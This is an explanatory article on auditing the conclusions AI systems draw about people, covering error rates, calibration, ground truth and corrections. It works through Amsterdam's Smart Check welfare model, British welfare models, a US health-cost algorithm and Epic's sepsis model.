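# Auditing what AI systems infer about people, and using the errors to correct the model

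## What an audit of inferences about people measures

Many AI systems draw conclusions about individual people. Welfare offices use them to score applications for the risk that they contain a mistake, and hospitals use them to score patients for the risk that they will get worse. Police use them to compare a face in a video still with a database of photographs, and online services use them to guess whether a user is under 18. Each of these is an inference about a person, meaning a conclusion the system draws about someone that the person did not state. An audit is a planned test of such inferences against a stated standard, and the system's owner or an outsider can run it.

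An inference differs from a recorded fact. *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?*, from the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, describes many AI outputs as a "statistically informed guess" about something that may be true of a person now or later. The legal principle of accuracy covers these outputs, but a system need not be 100% accurate to comply. The conclusion that someone is under 18 is right or wrong about that person, whereas an auditor can judge a risk score of 30% only over many people who received it, because for any one person the outcome will either happen or not.

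### Three faults

An inference is wrong when it does not match the facts about the person. A supermarket's loyalty scheme might infer from repeated nappy purchases that a customer has a baby, when he is buying them for his sister.

An unintended inference is one the system was not meant to make or use, and it may well be correct. A smart electricity meter is meant to measure consumption, but its readings can also reveal patterns of activity inside the home. *NIST updates privacy guidance on how AI can infer sensitive details* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses these meters as an example of how data processing can cause people problems. Version 1.1 of NIST's Privacy Framework also covers the risk that an AI model in use might infer sensitive details about someone. Accuracy does not excuse such inferences, because a more accurate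 guess about who is at home is more intrusive.

Errors can also be more common for some groups than for others. Suppose a self-checkout camera estimates customers' ages before alcohol sales, and mistakes 2% of adult men and 8% of adult women for minors. With equal numbers of men and women, an auditor who looked only at the average would report a 5% error rate and miss the difference.

Model integrity means that a model's inferences are accurate enough for their purpose and stay within it. (In computer security, the term usually refers to protection against tampering.) A model with integrity doesn't make too many wrong inferences, either on average or within any group, and doesn't make unintended ones. Both requirements depend on someone having written the purpose down. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* similarly says that even a sound model with accurate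 outputs can carry high risk "if it is misapplied or misused".

### Counting the errors

A hypothetical welfare office has 1,000 applications, of which 100 contain a mistake that should be investigated and 900 are in order. A model flags 150 for investigation. Statisticians lay out the result in a table called a confusion matrix.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs investigation | 60 | 40 | 100 |
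| In order | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

Four error measures follow from it:

- False positive rate: wrongly flagged ÷ all applications in order = 90/900 = 10%.
- False negative rate: missed ÷ all that need investigation = 40/100 = 40%.
- False discovery rate: wrongly flagged ÷ all flagged = 90/150 = 60%.
- False positive share: wrongly flagged ÷ everyone in the group = 90/1,000 = 9%.

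The same 90 people appear as 10%, 60% or 9%, depending on the denominator, so a reader learns very little from an "error rate" given without one. An office defending its model will probably quote the 10%. The 60% is more useful to an investigator opening the next file, because it means that most of the flagged applicants did nothing wrong. Overall accuracy is a poor guide when what the model looks for is rare. This model is right about 870 people, fewer than the 900 that a model flagging nobody would get right.

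Any of these figures can hide a difference between groups. Suppose 300 of the 900 applications that are in order come from people born abroad, and those 300 receive 60 of the 90 wrong flags. The false positive rate is then 20% for people born abroad and 5% for everyone else. NIST's *Measure*, part of the playbook for its AI Risk Management Framework, recommends breaking results down by characteristics such as race, age, gender, ability and region.

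The model estimates the probability that each application needs investigation, and the system flags a person if this score is above a threshold the office chooses. In the example, 50 applications score 60%, 100 score 30%, 100 score 10% and 750 score 4%. A threshold of 20% produces the matrix above. Changing the threshold changes all four measures, even though the model stays the same.

| Threshold | Flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed | False positive rate | False negative rate | False discovery rate | False positive share |
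|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 250 | 180 | 30 | 20% | 30% | 72% | 18% |
| 20% | 150 | 90 | 40 | 10% | 40% | 60% | 9% |
| 50% | 50 | 20 | 70 | 2.2% | 70% | 40% | 2% |

Lowering the threshold from 20% to 5% catches ten more faulty applications but leads to 90 more needless investigations. Whether that is worthwhile is a question of welfare policy that can't be settled with statistics.

Calibration is agreement between predicted and observed frequencies. The invented model is calibrated: 30 of the 50 applications it scored 60% needed investigation, as did 30 of the 100 it scored 30%, 10 of the 100 it scored 10%, and 30 of the 750 it scored 4%. If investigators had found only 15 faulty applications among the 50 scored 60%, the actual rate for that score would have been 30%. A model that gave every applicant a score of 10% would also be perfectly calibrated for this office, but it would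 not help the office choose which applications to investigate.

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) recounts the case of COMPAS, a tool that US criminal courts have used to score defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found racial disparities in its false positive rates and argued that the outcomes discriminated against Black defendants. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated across groups. Both claims can be true of the same data, because an imperfect model cannot in general be calibrated and also have equal error rates across groups that reoffend at different rates. An auditor who picks the measure after seeing the results can therefore pick one that favours a particular verdict, which is a good reason to state the standard first.

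### Where the truth comes from

All the calculations so far depend on knowing which 100 applications needed investigation. This record of what is true about each person is called the ground truth, and in practice it is the hardest part of an audit to get.

Sometimes a later outcome, such as whether a patient deteriorates, shows whether the system's inference was correct. This takes time, and a doctor who acts on an alert may prevent the event that would have confirmed it. Expert review is quicker, but experts disagree, and a caseworker who has already seen the system's score may lean towards it. Documents such as a passport can settle a person's age, if the person has one and is willing to hand it over. The person often knows the answer best, but may have a reason to lie or may never learn that the system inferred anything about them.

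*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists missing ground truth among the main barriers to checking whether a system still works as intended. The paper, written for NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It cites research which found that labels collected after deployment are often late, expensive or unavailable.

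Even when ground truth exists, it can be biased. Developers often need a proxy for something they cannot observe directly, and NIST gives hireability, honesty and the propensity to commit a crime as examples. Arrest is a common proxy for crime, but arrest records also reflect where the police patrol. If an auditor checks a crime model against arrest records, the model can pass while repeating any bias in them. NIST proposes showing that the proxy measures the concept it is supposed to measure, a property called construct validity.

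Another problem, called selective labels, occurs when ground truth exists only for some people, usually those the system flagged. The welfare office investigates its 150 flagged applicants and learns that 90 of their files were in order. It never opens the other 850 files, so it never finds the 40 faulty ones among them.

The office can compute its false discovery rate, 60%, but not its false negative rate. It cannot determine the false positive rate exactly either, since it does not know how many of the unflagged applications were free of faults. If it retrains the model on those 150 cases alone, it also risks a feedback loop, in which a model's outputs shape the data that later trains or tests it. The usual solution is to check some unflagged people at random. A random 200 of the 850 would contain nine or ten faulty applications on average, which is enough for only a rough estimate. By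 chance, the count could fall anywhere from about four to fifteen, which would put the false negative rate between roughly 22% and 52%. Random checks also put people through an investigation when nothing suggests their applications are faulty.

### From a finding to a correction

A useful audit is a cycle of measuring errors, diagnosing their cause, correcting it, and testing again. Diagnosis is the easiest step for organisations to skip. The 20% false positive rate among applicants born abroad might come from out-of-date income records, a threshold set too low, or training labels that reflect past caseworkers' suspicions, and each cause needs a different fix. NIST recommends that organisations define acceptable limits for errors and a course of action for when a system exceeds them. Many evidently have no such plan. One participant in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe found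 it unclear what should happen once monitoring detects an anomaly.

The narrowest repair is record correction, which fixes the stored conclusion about one person. It can be quick, and it may be all that matters to that person, but it doesn't change the model, which will still wrongly flag the next applicant with the same features.

An output filter is a rule outside the model that blocks or replaces certain outputs. For instance, it can keep a chatbot from naming a user's likely illness. But it catches only what its designers thought to list, and the system may still make the inference internally, where it may affect other outputs.

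Moving the threshold trades false positives against false negatives, as the table of thresholds shows. The change takes little effort and is easy to reverse, but it cannot help if the model ranks people in the wrong order, with careful applicants scoring above careless ones.

Changing the training data or the label addresses the cause of errors more directly. New examples can help with a group that the old data barely covered, and a better label can replace a bad proxy. Neither change has any effect until someone retrains the model, and more data can't supply a fact about people that nobody recorded.

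A model update changes the model itself, by retraining, reweighting, post-processing or editing. Its main advantage is that it can fix errors for people who never complained or never knew about them. It can also create new errors for people the old version got right. Vadlamani and colleagues argue that systems in use need corrections too quickly for full retraining, and they call for methods that lead directly from an audit result to an update.

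Some findings call for changing the rules on how scores are used, such as who may see a score, whether a person must check it before anyone acts on it, and how an applicant can appeal. Such rules can limit the harm from errors, and they are often the natural response to an unintended inference. But the model keeps making the same errors, and the rules protect people only to the extent that staff follow them.

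Withdrawing a system stops all of its errors at once, but it does not reverse past decisions. The caseworkers who take over also make mistakes, at a rate the office may never have measured.

NIST's *Manage*, the companion guidance on responding to risks, covers most of these options. It includes data rectification, rules that restrict outputs, system updates, changed procedures, appeal and deactivation. It also advises organisations to set criteria for returning an updated component to service. The second test belongs among those criteria. It should use the same measures and groups as the first, but with people whose data the developers did not use to make the repair.

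### Who tests, and when

An auditor's findings depend on how much of the system they can access. Vadlamani and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which a company's own teams can inspect the model and its training data, trusted third parties and regulators can see some or occasionally all of this, and outside researchers and users can only try inputs and look at outputs. Internal auditors can therefore trace an error to its cause far more easily, though external auditors have less reason to be lenient.

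Official guidance tries to make internal work more independent. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) recommends regular assessment by independent assessors, by internal experts who did not build the system, or by both. US bank regulators revised their guidance in April 2026, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. The regulators call such scrutiny "effective challenge", which in the Federal Reserve text means critical analysis by objective experts who can also bring about changes. NIST is rewriting its framework, partly because the White House told it in July 2025 to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, among other subjects, so the passages on comparing groups could change.

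A regulator's inspection may differ from both kinds of audit. *Checklist for AI Auditing*, which Galdon Clavell wrote in January 2023 for the European Data Protection Board's pool of experts, notes that an authority may be looking for evidence of an infringement and may examine only the processing of personal data. The checklist has inspectors look for defined thresholds for using a system's inferences and ask whether anyone compared the system with other options. Galdon Clavell concedes that an audit starts from an existing system and does not raise the question of whether that system should exist. An audit is therefore less likely to suggest withdrawing a system than any other correction.

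Monitoring is the continuous or regular measurement of a system in use, between audits. Much of it requires no ground truth. Software can compare this month's applicants and scores with those from the original tests and raise an alert when they diverge. The divergence may indicate drift, a change over time in the people scored or in how their features relate to the outcome. To learn whether the inferences have become less accurate, somebody still has to find out the truth about a sample of the people, and NIST advises checking outputs against new ground truth as it becomes available.

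## Amsterdam's welfare model, corrected for one bias and shelved for another

Between 2019 and 2023, Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation, found that it was biased, corrected the bias, and tried the corrected model on live applications. New biases appeared, and the city abandoned the model. Outsiders know an unusual amount about the case because the city released its code and internal documents in response to a public records request and later ran tests that journalists had designed. The fullest account of those tests is *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* by Lighthouse Reports, a newsroom that has investigated such systems in five European countries.

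In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to an investigator, who can request bank statements, summon the applicant and visit their home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted its Smart Check model to take over the caseworker's screening, so that investigators would receive fewer applications and find mistakes in a larger share of them. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

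A high score did not automatically lead to rejection. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in a Dutch public list of government algorithms, describes three human steps after the model's advice. One employee checked whether the application deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and a third made the decision. The main harm from a wrong inference was therefore a needless investigation, which could delay a payment the applicant badly needed.

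### The model and its training data

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Staff could see how much an applicant's assets, for example, raised or lowered the score. The model used 15 features, including past benefits, assets, and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality, and age, along with likely proxies such as postal codes. The system sent applications that scored above 0.56 for investigation.

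The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Someone had already found a reason to investigate these applications, so they were not typical. More than half were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only around 7% of the people they normally dealt with. The city also admitted that the labelling was open to interpretation. Sennay Ghebreab, who directs the Civic AI Lab at the University of Amsterdam and advised the city, warned that a model trained on such records inherits past biases. If caseworkers had been too quick to suspect one ethnic group, the model could learn that members of that group were more likely to have made mistakes.

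### The first test

The city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Human experts then examined the flagged applications, and their judgement served as the ground truth. Their findings had no consequences for the applicants, so the test was fairly safe.

The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. The city tested its caseworkers too and found that they had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

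Lighthouse Reports gives four measures for the original model, all of them calculated from the same confusion matrices:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |

Three of the four rows look worse for non-Dutch applicants. The false discovery rate looks worse for Dutch applicants, since the model was more likely to be wrong when it flagged a Dutch applicant than when it flagged a non-Dutch one.

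### Why the measures disagree

The groups differ in their base rate, the share of applications that need investigation. The true positive rate, which is one minus the false negative rate, is the share of faulty applications that the model catches. In a group of N people with base rate p, the model therefore correctly flags N × p × true positive rate people.

Precision is the share of flagged people whom the model flagged correctly, or one minus the false discovery rate. For every correct flag there are (1 − precision) ÷ precision wrong ones. Multiplying this by the number of correct flags gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing by the N × (1 − p) people whose applications are in order gives the false positive rate:

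False positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × true positive rate

The base rates can be worked out from the table. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the share of applications that were in order, which is 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for non-Dutch applicants. The base rates were therefore 47% and 60%, and the true positive rates come out at 44% and 59%. Putting these into the formula:

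- Dutch: 0.888 × 0.656 × 0.444 = 0.259
- Non-Dutch: 1.482 × 0.500 × 0.592 = 0.439

The middle term is smaller for non-Dutch applicants because flags on them were more often right. But the first term is two-thirds larger and the last is a third larger, which together outweigh the smaller middle term. The group had more faulty applications and the model caught more of them, so the wrong flags fell on a smaller pool of people whose applications were in order.

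These base rates are only as accurate as the labels. If the city's experts were quicker to call a foreigner's application worth investigating, the true gap between the groups was smaller than 13 points, and some flags they counted as correct were wrong. The rates are also far above 7%, and much closer to those in the training data than to those in an ordinary intake of applications.

The formula implies a theorem. If two groups have different base rates, and a model flags some people correctly and some wrongly in each, then its false discovery rate, false positive rate and false negative rate cannot all be equal across the groups. When precision and the true positive rate are the same for both groups, the first term of the formula still differs, so the false positive rates differ too. The theorem does not apply to a perfect model, because it flags no one wrongly.

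Lighthouse Reports goes further and argues that reducing bias on one measure will always increase it on another. That doesn't follow. Suppose there are two groups of 100 applicants, with 40 faulty applications in the first and 50 in the second. A model catches 90% of the faulty ones in each group, and wrongly flags 12 people in the first and 30 in the second. The false positive rates are 20% and 60%, the false discovery rates are 25% and 40%, and the shares flagged are 48% and 75%.

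Suppose that better income records spare 15 of the 30 people wrongly flagged in the second group. Its false positive rate falls to 30%, its false discovery rate to 25%, and its share flagged to 60%. The gap between the groups narrows on every measure, though a 10-point difference in false positive rates remains. The theorem only rules out closing all the gaps completely. Trade-offs become hard to avoid when a developer shifts errors between groups without giving the model any new information, as happened in Amsterdam.

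### The measure the city chose

Amsterdam decided to equalise the false positive share, so that needless investigations would fall on each group in proportion to its size. It rejected the false discovery rate because, in the city's view, that metric measured the model's efficiency and ignored the wider effect on vulnerable groups.

This is a reasonable choice because the harm in question was a needless investigation. It is also practical, since an office can calculate the false positive share without investigating anyone the model did not flag.

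Equal shares can still leave careful applicants facing unequal risks. With the base rates above, if both groups in Amsterdam had a false positive share of 13.70%, a Dutch applicant whose papers were in order would have a 26% chance of being wrongly flagged, compared with 34% for a non-Dutch applicant in the same position. Someone who has done nothing wrong might well care more about their own chance of being flagged than about the burden on their group as a whole.

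### Reweighting the training data

The team knew that the city would cancel the project if the bias remained. They chose reweighting, which leaves the training cases as they are but changes how much each one counts when the model learns. An error on a case with a weight of 2 counts as much as two errors on ordinary cases.

The standard formula sets the weights so that group and label are no longer related:

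Weight = (share of cases in the group × share of cases with the label) ÷ share of cases with both

Suppose a city has 100 past investigations, 60 of people with a Western nationality and 40 of people with a non-Western one. Half of the Western cases and three-quarters of the non-Western cases are labeled "worth investigating".

| | Cases | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 30 | 1.2 | 36 |
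| Western, not worth investigating | 30 | 0.8 | 24 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 30 | 0.8 | 24 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 10 | 1.6 | 16 |

The weight in the last row is 0.4 × 0.4 ÷ 0.1 = 1.6. After weighting, 60% of each group's total is worth investigating, so treating features typical of non-Western applicants as reasons to investigate no longer improves the model's predictions.

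Lighthouse Reports describes the city's weights in words but doesn't give its formula. The weights moved in the same directions as in this example, and Amsterdam may have used this formula or a variant of it.

Since nationality was not among the 15 features, reweighting could affect the model only through features that correlate with it. If non-Western applicants tended to have more addresses on file, reweighting would make having many addresses count for less for every applicant. The method also assumes that the model should ignore the difference between the groups' labels. That is right if the difference came from caseworkers' prejudice. But if one group really did make more mistakes on the forms, perhaps because the forms were in a second language, reweighting would remove a real pattern from the training data.

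The correction worked on the city's chosen measure, giving Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share. But the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially, as one would expect. Flags on non-Dutch applicants were already more reliable, and a model that flags fewer of these applicants will mostly drop the doubtful cases, which makes the remaining flags even more reliable.

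The reweighting did not help other groups, and it left some worse off. The city had tried to correct only the bias against foreign and non-Western nationals, and the model still wrongly flagged men more often than women. Full-time parents had already been wrongly flagged more often than other applicants, and the gap widened after the reweighting. A city spokesperson later said that the bias analysis had not covered whether applicants had children.

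Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned officials that balancing the results for migrants as a whole would not guarantee fairness to migrant women, or to migrant women in particular postal codes, and that such biases would be hard to detect. He was right about the method, because weights calculated from nationality alone do not balance any other characteristic.

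The team was still encouraged by internal tests, which showed a 20% improvement in accuracy over caseworkers. The city said in its Algorithm Register entry that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics, and judged applications better than a staff member could. The entry's status is now "Out of use", but it still included both statements after a September 2025 update.

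### The live pilot

The city tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023, and this time the flags had consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, while the city's register entry lists it as running from April to July.

The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, reversing the original gap. It also wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, although the original model had been biased against men. The model was supposed to reduce investigations, but it mostly increased them, and the applications it flagged were hardly more likely to warrant investigation than those caseworkers flagged.

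Accounts differ on how the city made that last comparison. Pulitzer Center reports that a human reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two directly. If Lighthouse is right, the city was comparing the pilot with caseworkers' earlier results on different applicants, which is much weaker evidence.

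That November, Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs in the city government, told the council that he was stopping the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with enormous bias. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

### What went wrong

The model probably led to too many investigations because more than half of its training cases were worth investigating, so its scores reflected a far higher rate of faulty applications than the city would see in practice. Suppose that the rate was 50% in training and is 7% among real applicants, and that faulty applications otherwise look the same in both. A score of 0.56 means odds of 56 to 44 in the training data. Adjusting for the lower base rate multiplies those odds by 7/93, so a person the city investigated at that score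 would have had about a 9% chance of a faulty application, rather than 56%.

Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was probably too low and that the city could easily have raised it. Raising it would have cut the number of investigations, but the low threshold doesn't explain why the wrong flags now fell more heavily on Dutch applicants and women.

Errors in the labels may partly explain the reversal. Like the pilot, caseworkers had wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often. The staff who checked the pilot's flags may have been readier to call a non-Dutch applicant's file suspicious, which would make some wrong flags on non-Dutch people look correct. But human experts had also judged the first test and found the opposite pattern, so biased labels can explain the reversal only if the two sets of reviewers applied different standards.

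Drift is another possible explanation. The applications in the first test were more than a year older than those in the pilot, and the weights had balanced the false positives for one mix of applicants. If the groups' base rates changed, or if features such as assets came to mean something different, that balance could have shifted in either direction.

Chance is hard to rule out as an explanation for the gap between women and men. If 800 men and 800 women applied and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men, a rate 22% higher among women would mean about 98 wrong flags. Even if the model treated both sexes alike, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. The same percentage gap would be stronger evidence if there were more wrong flags, but dividing the applicants by nationality leaves smaller groups and less certainty.

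The mismatch in base rates probably explains most of the over-flagging. Nobody has shown which of the other causes reversed the bias, or whether several did. To find out, the city would have had to compare the features of the two sets of applicants, have independent reviewers label a sample of files from both, and collect more cases.

### How far the outside audit can be trusted

European data protection law prevented the city from handing over individual applicants' records, so the journalists sent their code to city officials, who ran it on the real data and returned totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes the arrangement as the first of its kind, as far as the newsroom knows. The arrangement produced confusion matrices for eight characteristics, covering the training and test data, the first test and the pilot, before and after reweighting.

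This is more than most outside auditors get, but the journalists had to trust the city not to supply false numbers. They saw no sign that it had, and the results largely agreed with internal reports. A more serious problem is that the city could not fully reproduce its own work. It failed to recreate the original split between training and test data, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding would explain, though the conclusions were substantially the same. The matrices also covered only one characteristic at a time, so they can't settle de Zwart's question about migrant women.

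### Whether stopping was right

Several people who had worked on Smart Check wanted to continue. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, accepted that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating, but thought about 12 more months of testing and refinement was justified. Loek Berkers, one of the data scientists, pointed out that stopping meant going back to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found biased. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias the city had made no systematic attempt to correct. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by mid-2025.

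The opponents' objections did not depend on the pilot's results. In March 2022, the Participation Council, an advisory committee of benefit recipients and advocates, had asked the city to drop the experiment. It argued that an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and that the experiment affected people's fundamental rights. De Zwart thought it was illegitimate to judge citizens' future behaviour from data about the past. He asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, objected that officials had told the council about the pilot only in the month it was due to launch. She also thought the technical protocols had obscured political questions about profiling.

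Berkers and Chen are right that withdrawing the model did not make the process fair, but it did spare applicants the extra investigations, and the pilot gave little sign that those investigations benefited them. A longer test in which the scores, as in the first test, had no effect on applicants would have met de Koning's request at much less risk to them, but it would not have satisfied the Participation Council. Bodaar, who had hoped the system would make checks fairer, said in 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

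### A new test in Britain

Britain is now trying something similar. On 19 November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing an AI model that identifies claims for review in Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that the reviews check whether claimants are getting the right amount, and that a case at risk of being incorrect may involve an underpayment as well as an overpayment or fraud. The department says that staff will make all decisions, but researchers warn that some claimants could be disadvantaged. The test is a change of policy. In December 2024 a minister told Parliament that algorithmic risk scoring played no part in choosing these cases, according to the answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Universal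 Credit* (2024).

DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) analyses the fairness of a different model, which looks for fraud in requests for advances, the early payments that new claimants can ask for. Among requests from April 2024 to March 2025, the model referred non-UK nationals to staff 2.27 times as often as UK nationals. A referral counted as correct if a member of staff refused the advance, and referrals were correct about equally often for the two groups, with a ratio of 0.97.

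The department found minimal concern of discrimination. Amsterdam's measure, the share of a group wrongly referred, would have given a very different impression. It equals the share of the group referred multiplied by the share of those referrals that were wrong, so if referrals of non-UK nationals were no more reliable than others, the model wrongly referred at least 2.27 times as large a share of them. The model also did badly with older claimants. It referred 55- to 65-year-olds 2.8 times as often as 35- to 44-year-olds, and those referrals were correct only 0.58 times as often. DWP promised to retrain the model and repeat the analysis. It could not test for differences by race, because too few of the referred claimants had answered the optional equality questions.

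The British design is better than Amsterdam's in one respect. DWP also sends staff a random sample of requests the model rated low risk, and doesn't tell them which referrals came from the model. It therefore has some evidence about the fraud the model misses, and its staff are less likely to be influenced by the score.

The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which oversees the rights of EU citizens in Britain after Brexit, closed an inquiry into the advances model in August 2026 without further action. IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) relies partly on classified information, including evidence that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. This evidence alone is weak reassurance, since Smart Check did not use nationality either.

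Shortly before the news of the case-review test, the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models referred for investigation each year, and what the referral and outcome rates were by protected characteristic. The department answered, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. It gave no rates for any group.

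## Two hospital risk models and the outcomes they are judged by

Amsterdam's developers changed how much each training case counted but kept the labels. In two American hospital models, the label was a large part of the problem. One model predicted what patients would cost, when hospitals wanted to know how ill they were. The other warned of sepsis, and its developer and outside researchers disagreed about what counted as a case. With both models, treating a patient can also prevent the outcome that the model predicted. This difficulty hardly arises with welfare applications, because investigating one doesn't change whether it contained a mistake.

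### A cost model used to find sick patients

Many US health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to help choose the patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues audited one of the most widely used. Industry estimates at the time suggested that such tools scored about 200 million Americans a year.

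The algorithm calculated a risk score from a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs. The hospital in the study automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for its programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The developer had left race out of the inputs.

The auditors had the scores, the inputs, the target the algorithm was trained to predict, and medical records showing how ill the patients turned out to be. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015, and asked whether people with equal scores were equally ill. This is a calibration test with health as the outcome. For every score r, an unbiased algorithm should satisfy:

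Average illness of Black patients with score r = average illness of White patients with score r

At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. At equal scores, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

To estimate how many places Black patients lost because of this, the auditors simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5% in the simulation.

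The cause was the label the developer had trained the algorithm to predict, a patient's total medical spending in the following year. The developer had reasonably assumed that sicker people cost more. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients. All of them had insurance, so the auditors pointed to other barriers, such as transport, work and childcare, and to discrimination and mistrust of doctors. An accurate forecast of spending therefore ranked many Black patients below White patients who were no sicker.

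The algorithm would have passed an audit against its own target, cost. At the median score, later costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients, and in the top 5% of scores they were $35,541 and $34,059. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated ten leading algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. A larger sample or a breakdown by race would not have exposed the fault, because the evaluators would still have been comparing predicted costs with actual costs.

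Doctors, who made many of the enrolment decisions, corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had drawn patients at random from each band of scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health within each band.

### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models on the same data with the same method, changing only the label. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

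| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The proportion of Black patients in the group was nearly twice as high with one model as with another. A developer comparing overall accuracy might still have seen little reason to prefer any of them, because each model did best on its own label and reasonably well on the others.

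The auditors took their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. Among them, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two teams then kept the inputs and the training process but replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

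This simple change produced a large improvement, and unlike Amsterdam's reweighting, it gave the model a label closer to what its users wanted to know. But the test favored the new label, because it measured bias by counting chronic conditions and the label was itself partly a measure of health. Blood tests would have been a more independent check. The count of conditions also depends on access to care, since a doctor has to diagnose a disease before it enters the record. Black patients in the study made fewer outpatient visits, so the count may have understated how ill they were.

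The 84% also comes from past records. In 2019 the auditors were working unpaid with the manufacturer and hoped to include the improvement in a future version. They later offered free help to others with biased health care algorithms, according to NIHCM's *Research Insights*.

If the care programme had made its participants much healthier, patients with high scores would have looked less ill in the audit than they were when the algorithm scored them. Obermeyer and colleagues ran several checks to rule out a large effect like this. The effect is much harder to rule out with a sepsis alert, because the alert is meant to prompt fast treatment.

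### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that can make organs fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, released a model that gives hospital patients a sepsis risk score between 0 and 100. Epic built it using data from 405,000 patient encounters, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Researchers usually judge such a model by its area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, so moving the threshold doesn't change it.

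*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model's AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases, although it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only about 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis.

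According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that a higher threshold would reduce false positives and suit nurses and attending physicians. That is true, but the model would also have missed more cases at a higher threshold, and it was already missing two-thirds of them.

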